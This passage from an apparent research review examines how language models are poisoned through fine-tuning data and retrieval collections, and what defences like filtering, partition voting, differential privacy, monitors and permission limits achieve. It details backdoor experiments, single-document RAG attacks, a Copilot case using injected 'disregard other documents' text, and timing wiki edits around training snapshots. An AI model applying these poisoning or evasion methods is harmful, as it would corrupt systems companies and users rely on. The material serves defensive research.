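| Qwen3, 4 billion | none | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | clean | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |

Both poisoned models dismissed every malicious alert about Alice, but they were far more accurate overall than the original models. A team that compared only overall accuracy would have seen a large improvement.

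However, the experiment does not show that the models learned a rule specific to Alice. About 85% of the alerts were benign, so a model that called every alert benign would have scored about 85% on the general test, slightly more than the poisoned models. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how often the poisoned models dismissed malicious alerts about other users. The models may have dismissed too many alerts about every user, especially Qwen3, which dismissed 71% of the alerts about Alice even after clean training. The rise from 20% to 100% in Llama is better evidence that the poison had an effect, but it doesn't show that the effect was limited to Alice.

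The study also provides little evidence about corpus size, because the amount of clean data never changed. But staff could easily produce the kind of poison it used. If a company trained a model on its analysts' past decisions, an analyst who kept closing one colleague's alerts without investigating them would be creating poisoned examples. The analyst might do this in good faith, for instance because the colleague was an administrator whose normal work set off many alerts.

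### Ten poisoned examples in a thousand

In *PoisonForge* (May 2026), Sun, Suri and colleagues tested poison that affects one task and needs no special trigger. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and 10 poisoned examples from another task, such as writing a poem or story from a title. Each poisoned answer mentioned an item the attacker wanted to promote, which could be a year, an animal, a place or a person. An attack counted as successful when the model mentioned such an item while doing the poisoned task.

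At the setting that worked best for the attacker on each model, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12 models, and the highest rate was 91.5%. Averaged over all models and settings, the success rate was 38.8% for writing from a title, 22.0% for expanding a summary into a story, and 12.3% for writing a story around given facts.

The items appeared in only about 0.5% of answers to other tasks, and the models' scores on standard benchmarks changed by one percentage point on average. A company that tested its new model on general questions would probably not notice a problem.

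The content of the poison mattered more than the size of the model. Mentioning the item five times in each poisoned answer instead of once roughly doubled the success rate. Models could also generalise from very few examples. In one setting, the 10 poisoned answers contained seven different years, but the trained models used an average of 39 different years, most of which were not in the poison. With people's names, the models mostly repeated those they had seen.

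The 1,000 clean examples included none from the target task, so the 10 poisoned examples were the only relevant ones. The same would be true of a company procedure that appears only on the edited pages. If the clean data had included 50 examples of the target task, as it did for each of the other 20 tasks, the poison would have been 10 of 60 relevant examples, and the attack might have been much less effective.

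The attack succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA and only 4.7% of the time when the researchers trained all the model's parameters. Sun and colleagues suggest that full training spreads the poison's effect too thinly. But the LoRA runs also used ten times the learning rate, which could explain much of the difference.

They also doubled the number of poison examples to 20 for one model on the hardest of the three tasks. The success rate rose in seven of eight settings, in one case from 4.8% to 28.6%. Because the clean data stayed the same, the poison share doubled along with the count, so we can't tell from this result which of them mattered.

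### An illustrative company with 20,000 pages

In this hypothetical example, a company has a wiki of 20,000 pages, and a program writes five question-and-answer pairs from each page, giving 100,000 training examples. One employee edits 30 pages so that they all recommend the same supplier. If every pair from those pages repeats the recommendation, the training data contains 150 poison examples.

| Case | Poison examples | All training examples | Poison share |
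|---|---|---|---|
| Security alerts | about 100 | 1,100 | 9% |
| *PoisonForge* | 10 | 1,010 | 1% |
| Illustrative company | 150 | 100,000 | 0.15% |

The company's training data contains more poisoned examples than the data in either experiment, but they make up a smaller share of the total. The fine-tuning studies that varied the amount of clean data suggest that the count matters more than the share, at least for attacks with a distinctive trigger. If the share determined success, the employee would have much less influence than the attackers in the two experiments.

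By that standard, 150 examples are enough for several simple behaviours, such as switching language or giving a wrong label. Planting a hidden command in an agent took 750 or more, so at five examples per page, the employee would have to alter at least 150 pages.

The comparison may overstate the employee's power. Some of the five questions may be about parts of the page the employee didn't change. If only one in five is about the recommendation, there are 30 poison examples, which is near the bottom of the published range. Rewriting pages as questions and answers may also remove some of the poison. At the survival rates Graf and colleagues measured for paraphrased web pages, about 98 of the 150 examples would still contain the recommendation, but only about 10 would still contain a trigger.

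The wiki may also contain competing pages. If no other page discusses how to choose a supplier, all the relevant examples are poisoned. If 300 other pages tell staff to compare several suppliers, they supply 1,500 competing examples, and the poisoned share falls to 150 of 1,650 relevant examples, or 9%. Another 20,000 pages about holidays and office equipment would not change that share.

A company can also enlarge its training data without adding any new information. If the program wrote 20 pairs per page instead of five, the dataset would grow to 400,000 examples and the number of poisoned ones would quadruple to 600, so their share would stay at 0.15%. The 450 extra poisoned examples would be variations on the same 30 pages, so they would probably strengthen the attack less than 450 independently written ones would.

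### Why repeated examples are not new ones

Suppose the company's model reads the whole dataset three times. It then meets poison 450 times, but this is not equivalent to 450 different poison examples. Reading an example again has less effect once the model has begun to learn it. When a model gives probability *p* to the next token in a training example, the step raises that token's score with a force proportional to

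1 − *p*

If the model gives a planted word a probability of 10% on the first reading, the force is 0.9. If the probability has risen to 50% by the second reading and 80% by the third, the force falls to 0.5 and then 0.2. The three forces total 1.6, compared with 2.7 if each had been as strong as the first.

The model is likely to predict a new example in different wording less accurately than a repeated one, so the new example has a stronger effect. A model that reads the same question three times may also just memorise the answer, while three different questions make it more likely to use the claim elsewhere. Wan and colleagues' poison likewise did far more damage when they spread the same number of examples over more tasks.

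Repetition still helps the poisoner, as the same researchers found when they increased the number of passes through the data. The 150 examples therefore probably have more effect after three passes than after one, though less than 450 different examples would. How much more is unknown, because no study seems to have directly compared repeating poison examples with adding new ones. Sun and colleagues trained their models for six passes on data containing the 10 poison examples, but they didn't test a single pass with 60 different examples.

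The five pairs from each page fall somewhere in between. They are worded differently but come from the same page, so they vary less than five pairs from five pages.

### One payment rule and four correct pages

The same employee would find it harder to change a rule that several pages state. Suppose five pages say that payments above $10,000 need two approvals, and the employee changes the figure to $50,000 on one of them. If the program writes five pairs about the limit from each page, it produces 5 poison examples and 20 correct ones.

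Nobody seems to have trained a model on one wrong internal page alongside several correct ones, so these estimates are inferences. The counting model gives the wrong limit a probability of 20%, but real models may produce it less often. In the maths experiments, models chose a false rule in 90% of comparisons when it made up 80% of the text. If the same holds in reverse, they would choose a false rule on 20% of the pages in about 10% of comparisons. The company's model would then usually give the correct limit, but if hundreds of employees ask, even occasional wrong answers would be a problem.

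The model may also learn neither figure reliably. Five poison examples are fewer than any of the fine-tuning attacks needed, and even 20 correct examples may not be enough to teach an unfamiliar number. It might then guess from what it knows of other companies.

The employee would have to edit three of the five pages to make the wrong limit appear in most of them. Someone who could only add pages would need six new ones to outnumber the five correct originals. Careless data cleaning could make poisoning easier. If the employee altered one page and the other four were exact copies, deleting duplicates would leave one correct page and one altered page, so half of the relevant text would be wrong.

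These figures would be the same whether the company's wiki had 20,000 pages or two million, because only the other pages about the payment limit offset the altered one.

A false exception might be harder for the correct pages to counteract than a false rule. If the altered page exempted one supplier from the limit, the other four pages would only partly contradict it, because they would state the general rule without mentioning that supplier. The supplier's name could act much like a rare trigger.

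### Looking documents up instead of training on them

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the model's parameters stay the same and the documents remain in a searchable collection. Software splits the documents into passages and usually turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software turns the question into numbers too, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the prompt that the model answers.

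A poisoned document therefore works if it is among the few passages that the search selects and the model then accepts its claim, and one copy can be enough. The early attack PoisonedRAG added several false passages for each question it targeted. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reported much better results with a single document. The researchers chose 100 questions for each of three large collections and added one false document per question. The search selected five passages each time, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers. The table shows how often the model endorsed the false answer, compared with two earlier attacks that also used a single document.

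| Collection | Passages | New attack | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 82% | 34% | 65% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 82% | 33% | 49% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 40% | 14% | 60% |

In the largest collection, one document is about 0.00001% of the passages, but a fifth of what the model reads if the search selects it. The results don't clearly show that a larger collection offers protection. The new attack did worst on the largest collection, but it did equally well on the other two, although one is almost twice the size of the other. CorruptRAG did better on the largest collection than on the middle one. The collections also differ in their questions and text quality, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the keyword-heavy searches in MS MARCO suit a different style of document. To isolate the effect of size, they would have had to add unrelated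 passages to a single collection.

Additional passages should help only if they match the question well enough to push the poison out of the top five, or if they appear beside it and state the correct answer. Competing documents play the same role in training.

A plain error can also mislead a retrieval system. When Zhao and colleagues reduced their document to a simple statement of the false answer, it still misled the system on 55% of the Natural Questions targets. But they had written the document to match the question closely, so the system would probably retrieve an ordinary outdated page less often.

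A model can be made more resistant to false passages by having it compare them with what it learned in training. This lowered the new attack's success rate from 82% to 30% on Natural Questions and from 82% to 46% on HotpotQA. It would probably help less with an altered page about a company's payment limit, because a general model wouldn't have learned that limit in training.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested false documents in Microsoft's Copilot, a real workplace product, using an invented company. An employee wrote a sales report claiming that revenue had fallen, while the genuine report said it had risen. When a manager asked about sales, Copilot presented both versions with links to both documents, so the manager could see the conflict. The attack succeeded only after the employee added text to the false report telling Copilot to disregard other documents.

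The payment example might turn out the same way. If the search selected all five pages, the model's input would include one page with a limit of $50,000 and four with a limit of $10,000, and its answer could point out the conflict. If the search selected only the altered page, the input would contain no sign of a conflict, and the model would probably repeat the wrong limit. A fine-tuned model can't compare the pages when it answers, because it has only its trained parameters, and it can't reliably link to the page that the wrong limit came from.

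The two approaches differ most in what happens after someone discovers the false page. Correcting or deleting the page removes the false content from a retrieval system, although not always immediately. In 2024, RoyChowdhury and colleagues found that a deleted document could still influence Copilot's answers because the system had kept a cached copy. Microsoft may have changed this since. Deleting the page doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. The company would have to retrain from an earlier version without the poison, or fine-tune further on corrected examples, which might not replace the false rule.

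This is one reason OWASP recommends keeping text supplied by users in a searchable database, where the company can change it without retraining the model.

A retrieval system uses the false page only while it remains in the collection, so the poisoner has to leave it where colleagues may notice it. If a model is trained on a copy of the wiki, the page has to be false only when the copy is made. An employee who knew the date could alter the page shortly before the copy and restore it afterward, much as an attacker could time edits to Wikipedia's snapshots. The live wiki would then look correct, but the model would still give the wrong answer.

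## Defences and what corpus size does to them

A company can't easily remove a false page's influence from a trained model, so it is better to catch the page before training. A larger corpus is harder for people to check, but it strengthens the defence of having many separately trained models vote on each answer. Corpus size makes no difference to defences that check or limit an agent's actions.

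### How much a filter has to catch

If an attacker plants 1,000 documents for a backdoor that works with 250, a filter has to catch more than 75% of them to leave fewer than 250. Even that may not stop the attack, because Souly and colleagues tested 100 and 250 documents but nothing in between. The filter would have to catch 90% to leave 100, the number at which their attack failed.

If a filter catches a share *c* of the poison, an attacker who needs *t* documents to get through has to plant

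*t* / (1 − *c*)

For 250 poisoned documents to survive, an attacker would have to plant 2,500 if the filter catches 90% of them and 25,000 if it catches 99%. The size of the corpus doesn't appear in the formula, but it determines the number of false alarms. The table assumes a filter that catches 80% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents.

| | Web corpus | Company wiki |
|---|---|---|
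| Documents | 10 million | 20,000 |
| Poison documents | 1,000 | 30 |
| Poison documents flagged | 800 | 24 |
| Clean documents flagged | about 100,000 | about 200 |
| Poison among flagged documents | 0.8% | 11% |

A small corpus may be easier to poison, but it is also much easier to audit. At two minutes per document, one person could read everything flagged in the wiki in a day, but would need more than a year and a half for the web corpus.

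A developer training on 10 million web pages would probably delete everything the filter flagged, since losing 1% of them does little harm. The same policy could delete a company's only page on some procedure, so someone needs to check each flagged page first. The filter would also miss six of the 30 poisoned pages. At five training examples per page, those six would produce 30 poison examples, enough for the easiest fine-tuning attacks.

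The share of poisoned text that a real filter catches depends on the kind of poison. Gibberish is easy to catch because a language model predicts it badly. A page that states a false refund limit reads like any other page, so only someone who knows the correct limit would notice the error.

### Controls on contributors

An edit history shows who changed a page and when, and a saved copy of each training set shows which models trained on the changed version. OWASP recommends tracking where data came from, keeping datasets under version control, vetting data suppliers and filtering out anomalous data, but it gives no test results for any of these measures.

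It also recommends monitoring the training loss for signs of poisoning. That advice looks doubtful, because the loss in *SilentCall* didn't show which runs had picked up the backdoor.

Reviewing only the pages that have changed since the last training run takes less work than reading the whole wiki. If staff change 2% of 20,000 pages between runs, reviewers have 400 to read. Showing reviewers the old and new versions side by side also helps, because a payment limit that has been raised from $10,000 to $50,000 is then hard to miss.

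A company could also cap the number of training examples from any one author. The cap should be a fixed number, because the number of poison examples mattered more than their share in most of the backdoor experiments. A cap of 0.1% of the dataset would allow one author 100 examples in a dataset of 100,000 but 1,000 in a dataset of a million.

A cap low enough to stop the easiest attacks would discard most of the wiki. Suppose 200 employees wrote the 20,000 pages, which supply 100,000 examples. A cap of 10 per author would leave at most 2,000 examples, and it wouldn't rule out the *PoisonForge* attack, which used only 10 poison examples. A separate cap for each subject would discard fewer examples, since few people write dozens of pages on how to choose a supplier, but someone would have to sort the pages by subject. Neither cap would help much if one person controlled several accounts.

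The company could copy its wiki at a random moment each month, which would make it harder to poison the corpus by altering a page briefly and then restoring it. A false version that stood for one day would have about a 1 in 30 chance of being copied. Alternatively, the company could train only on versions that had stood for two weeks, which would give colleagues time to notice a false one. The delay would help little with pages that nobody reads, and a large wiki probably has many of those.

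Removing near-duplicates, documents that share most of their wording, limits how many copies of one text an attacker can get into the corpus. It would have removed nearly all the poison in the brand experiments by Graf and colleagues, which repeated the same 40 texts. It misses the same claim in different wording, and in a company's corpus it can delete correct copies of a page while leaving an altered one.

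A developer who keeps an earlier model and dataset they trust can go back to them after discovering poison. Retraining from there costs more with a larger corpus. Repeating a fine-tuning run on 100,000 examples is fairly cheap, but a developer who finds poison in a pretraining corpus may have to repeat the most expensive stage of training. They can instead train the poisoned model further on clean data, which removes some backdoors but not others.

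Researchers have tested two other measures that act on the data before training. Rewriting web pages removes most triggers but keeps most false claims. Checking file hashes detects altered downloads but also rejects many usable ones. Nobody seems to have tested author caps, delays or copying at random times against poisoning in a company's documents.

### A vote among separately trained models

Unlike these controls, two other methods guarantee that a model can withstand a particular number of poison documents, whatever those documents contain.

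In partition voting, the developer divides the training documents into separate groups and trains one model on each. The models then vote on each token of an answer, and the token with the most votes is chosen. A poison document belongs to only one group, so it can change only one model's vote.

Suppose 250 models vote 180 to 70. In the worst case, each poison document makes one model switch from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two votes. After 54 switches the vote is 126 to 124, and the original answer still wins. One more produces a tie. In general, the result survives any *k* poison documents if

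*V*₁ − *V*₂ ≥ 2*k* + 1

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up.

This rule is pessimistic because it assumes that a single document can always change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information from inside the models to measure the worst case, but only for attacks that change labels.

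*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts partition voting to language models. Ghitu and Wicker argue that many changes in wording are harmless, so a developer may care more about how much poison it would take to produce one particular harmful output. This can take more poison than changing the output at all. If the harmful answer starts with no votes in the example above, an attacker has to move 91 votes from the leader to the harmful answer for it to win by 91 to 89.

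A whole sentence is harder to protect than a single token, because each token depends on the ones before it. The models can vote on every token, in which case the sentence is only as secure as its least secure token. Alternatively, each model can write a phrase, and the models then vote on whole phrases. This is faster, but models that word the same answer differently split the vote.

In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of an agent choosing software tools into 500 groups of 100. They fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each group, which took less than two hours on one graphics processor. For the median test question, an attacker would have had to alter at least 249 examples to make the agent choose a different tool, close to the maximum guarantee of about 250 possible with 500 models.

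Running all 500 models one after another took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them at the same time would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each model made answers about six times faster, but it lowered accuracy from 67% to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples. The original model scored 40% without any fine-tuning, but that comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the company would lose by splitting its data instead of training one model on all of it.

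With partition voting, a larger corpus protects against a fixed number of poison examples. If each model needs 100 examples, a dataset of 5,000 supports 50 models, and the guarantee can't exceed about 25 poison examples. A dataset of 50,000 supports 500 models and raises the limit to about 250. Both limits are about 0.5% of the data. The Lethal Dose Conjecture gives a ceiling of roughly 500 poison examples for the larger dataset, if 100 clean examples is the minimum a model needs.

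The illustrative company would get less protection than these figures suggest. Its program writes five examples from each page, and if those examples go to five different groups, one altered page can change five votes. A vote that survives 54 poison examples would then survive only 10 altered pages. The company could fix this by keeping each page's examples in the same group.

However, only five pages state the company's payment limit. If all the examples from a page go to the same model, at most five of the 500 models are trained on it, and the other 495 have to answer without that information. Voting therefore works better for skills taught by examples throughout the dataset, such as choosing the right tool, than for facts found on only a few pages.

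All the models also start from the same pretrained model, so the guarantee doesn't cover poison in the pretraining corpus. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the open problems.

They also tested voting against an actual attack on preference data. The attacker altered 10% of the data, far more than a vote among 20 models is guaranteed to withstand. Voting still lowered the attack's success rate in all 24 comparisons, in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%.

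Splitting the data at random would leave the poison share in each group at about 10% but cut the number of poison examples per model to a twentieth, so the result fits the view that the count matters more than the share. But voting also suppresses any behaviour that most of the models don't show, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the lower count.

### Differential privacy

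The other guarantee comes from differential privacy, a method designed to stop models from revealing personal records. It limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, so it also limits the effect of one poison document. If datasets *D* and *D′* differ by one record, then for any outcome of training,

probability with *D′* ≤ e^*ε* × probability with *D*

A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection. (Practical versions add a small extra term.) With *k* poison documents, the inequality applies *k* times, so the factor becomes e^(*kε*).

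Suppose clean training has a 0.1% chance of producing a model with some unwanted behaviour. With *ε* = 1, one poison document can raise that chance to at most 0.27%, and five to at most 14.8%. With seven, the bound passes 100% and no longer limits the risk. Setting *ε* to 0.1 keeps the bound below 100% for up to about 69 documents.

The corpus size doesn't appear in this bound either, but with a larger corpus, the same guarantee reduces the model's accuracy less. The usual training method, DP-SGD, shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, then adds random noise to the total for each batch. A larger corpus allows larger batches without weakening the guarantee, and the same noise is then smaller relative to the combined gradient of the clean examples.

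DP-SGD can protect a model much better in practice than its formal guarantee implies. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing how defences and risks interact, describes a backdoor planted with 67 poison records. The backdoor succeeded 98.9% of the time after ordinary training, but only 2.0% of the time after DP-SGD with *ε* = 1 and 3.6% with *ε* = 8, even though the formal bound is useless for 67 records at either setting.

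With 3,367 poison records, DP-SGD made no difference. Testing only one of these counts would have been misleading about the defence. The paper also cites earlier work in which private models were sometimes more vulnerable than ordinary ones, because the noise and the poison reduced accuracy on the same records.

Differentially private training is practical for language models. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites studies in which carefully tuned private models stayed competitive with ordinary ones. *DP-SelFT* (2026) uses the method to fine-tune an open model on proprietary documents that must not leave the premises, a situation much like the company's. Both papers aim to protect privacy, so their results don't show how well the models would resist poisoning.

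A more basic drawback for a company is that, if the method stops a single page from teaching the model a false refund limit, the company can't use a single page to teach it the true limit either. It would have to state each important rule on many pages or let the model look the rules up.

### Monitoring an agent's actions

When a model can take actions, a company can check each one before it happens. *SilentCall* presents a monitor for agents that run computer commands. A small classifier first rates every command as safe, suspicious or critical in about 4 milliseconds. A language model with 2 billion parameters then reads the conversation around each critical command and decides whether the user's request justifies the command.

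In a test of the monitor on 10,007 commands, the classifier alone caught every malicious command but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. Adding the language model cut false alarms to 1.73% without missing a malicious command, and took about half a second per command on average. A larger commercial model lowered false alarms to 0.67% but took about two seconds. A smaller one missed two malicious commands that the classifier had flagged.

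The 100% detection rate may not hold for other attacks, because the test used only one malicious command, placed in different conversations. The false-alarm rate is better evidence of how the monitor would perform in use, because the legitimate commands were much more varied. At that rate, an agent that runs 1,000 legitimate commands a day would set off about 17 false alarms. If real attacks were rare, nearly every alarm would be false, and staff might start to ignore them.

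The monitor works the same way regardless of how many documents the attacker poisoned or how large the corpus is. It would also catch a harmful command that had nothing to do with poisoning. But it examines only commands, so it would miss an agent giving false information about a refund limit.

### Testing the trained model

Standard benchmarks are poor at finding backdoors. *SilentCall* compared poisoned models with a model fine-tuned on the clean data alone, using four tests of truthfulness, bias and safety. On the truthfulness test, the larger poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of the clean one.

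Making the model's output more random worked better. At the highest setting the researchers tried, the poisoned models produced the hidden command on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts without the trigger. The clean model never produced it in 12,000 trials. However, the researchers already knew which command to look for, and a company wouldn't.

They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved each model's parameters from their original values, and found that the poisoned models' parameters had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as those of clean models. The comparison requires training a clean model in the same way as the suspect one, which is more realistic for a website that distributes models than for an ordinary company.

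Poison without a trigger needs a different test. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents one for the kind of attack in *PoisonForge*, where a model promotes something whenever it does a certain task. The method compares a fine-tuned model with the original on 141 tasks and selects the three on which their predictions differ most. It then collects 90 responses from each model for each of these tasks, and reports the fine-tuned model as poisoned if some word or phrase appears in at least 60% of its responses and in none of the original's.

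They tested it on 108 poisoned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poison examples. It reported the right task for 56 of them. It did much better on attacks that worked, identifying 45 of the 53 models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

More poison made the attack easier to find. When the researchers told the method which task to examine, it detected 15 of the 36 models with 10 poison examples and 25 of the 36 with 50.

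More varied clean data made the attack harder to find. With 30 poison examples and clean data from 20 tasks, the method reported the right task for 8 of 12 models. With clean data from 40 or 100 tasks, it did so for at most 2 of 12, because ordinary training had changed the models' predictions on other tasks even more. Checking ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to 8 but required generating 3.3 times as much text.

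The method can also miss an attack on a task that isn't on its list. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It might also raise false alarms on a company's own model, because training on internal documents is supposed to introduce new product names and rules, which could look just like planted content. Someone who knows the company's policies would have to decide whether a repeated recommendation belonged there.

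Microsoft's researchers have developed a scan for models that companies download from others. According to AI News, it doesn't require knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. The scan relies partly on poisoned models' tendency to memorise their training data.

A downloaded model can also contain a backdoor that did not come from its training documents. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent, and that frontier AI agents can detect such edits. Checking the training documents would not reveal them. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is still no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors.

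### Limits on an agent's permissions

Since no test can rule out a backdoor, a company also has to limit what a poisoned model could do. A poisoned document used to do little more than skew an answer, but workplace agents can now send email, create files and change calendars (The Hacker News, 2026). *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and models can lead coding agents to run malicious code. The possible harm depends on the agent's permissions, which, as Syros and colleagues observe, are often the same as the user's.

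Permissions can limit the harm from poisoning. In the payment example, an agent that has learned the false limit of $50,000 and can make payments on its own may send $40,000 without a second approval. If the payment software itself requires two approvals above $10,000, it will block that payment until there is a second approval. Similarly, an agent that can connect only to approved addresses can't upload passwords to an attacker's server, even if a backdoor makes it try.

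Requiring a person to approve every action is less reliable than it seems. *SilentCall* predicts that users will review commands at first, then switch to automatic approval after the agent has worked well for a while. Asking for approval only before payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse would give people fewer requests to read.

Permissions can't prevent an agent from misusing access that it needs for its job. The poisoned models that dismissed security alerts about Alice did only what such a model would have permission to do. A company could have staff recheck a random 5% of dismissed alerts. If the model had wrongly dismissed 20 alerts about Alice, the sample would have about a 64% chance of including at least one of them.
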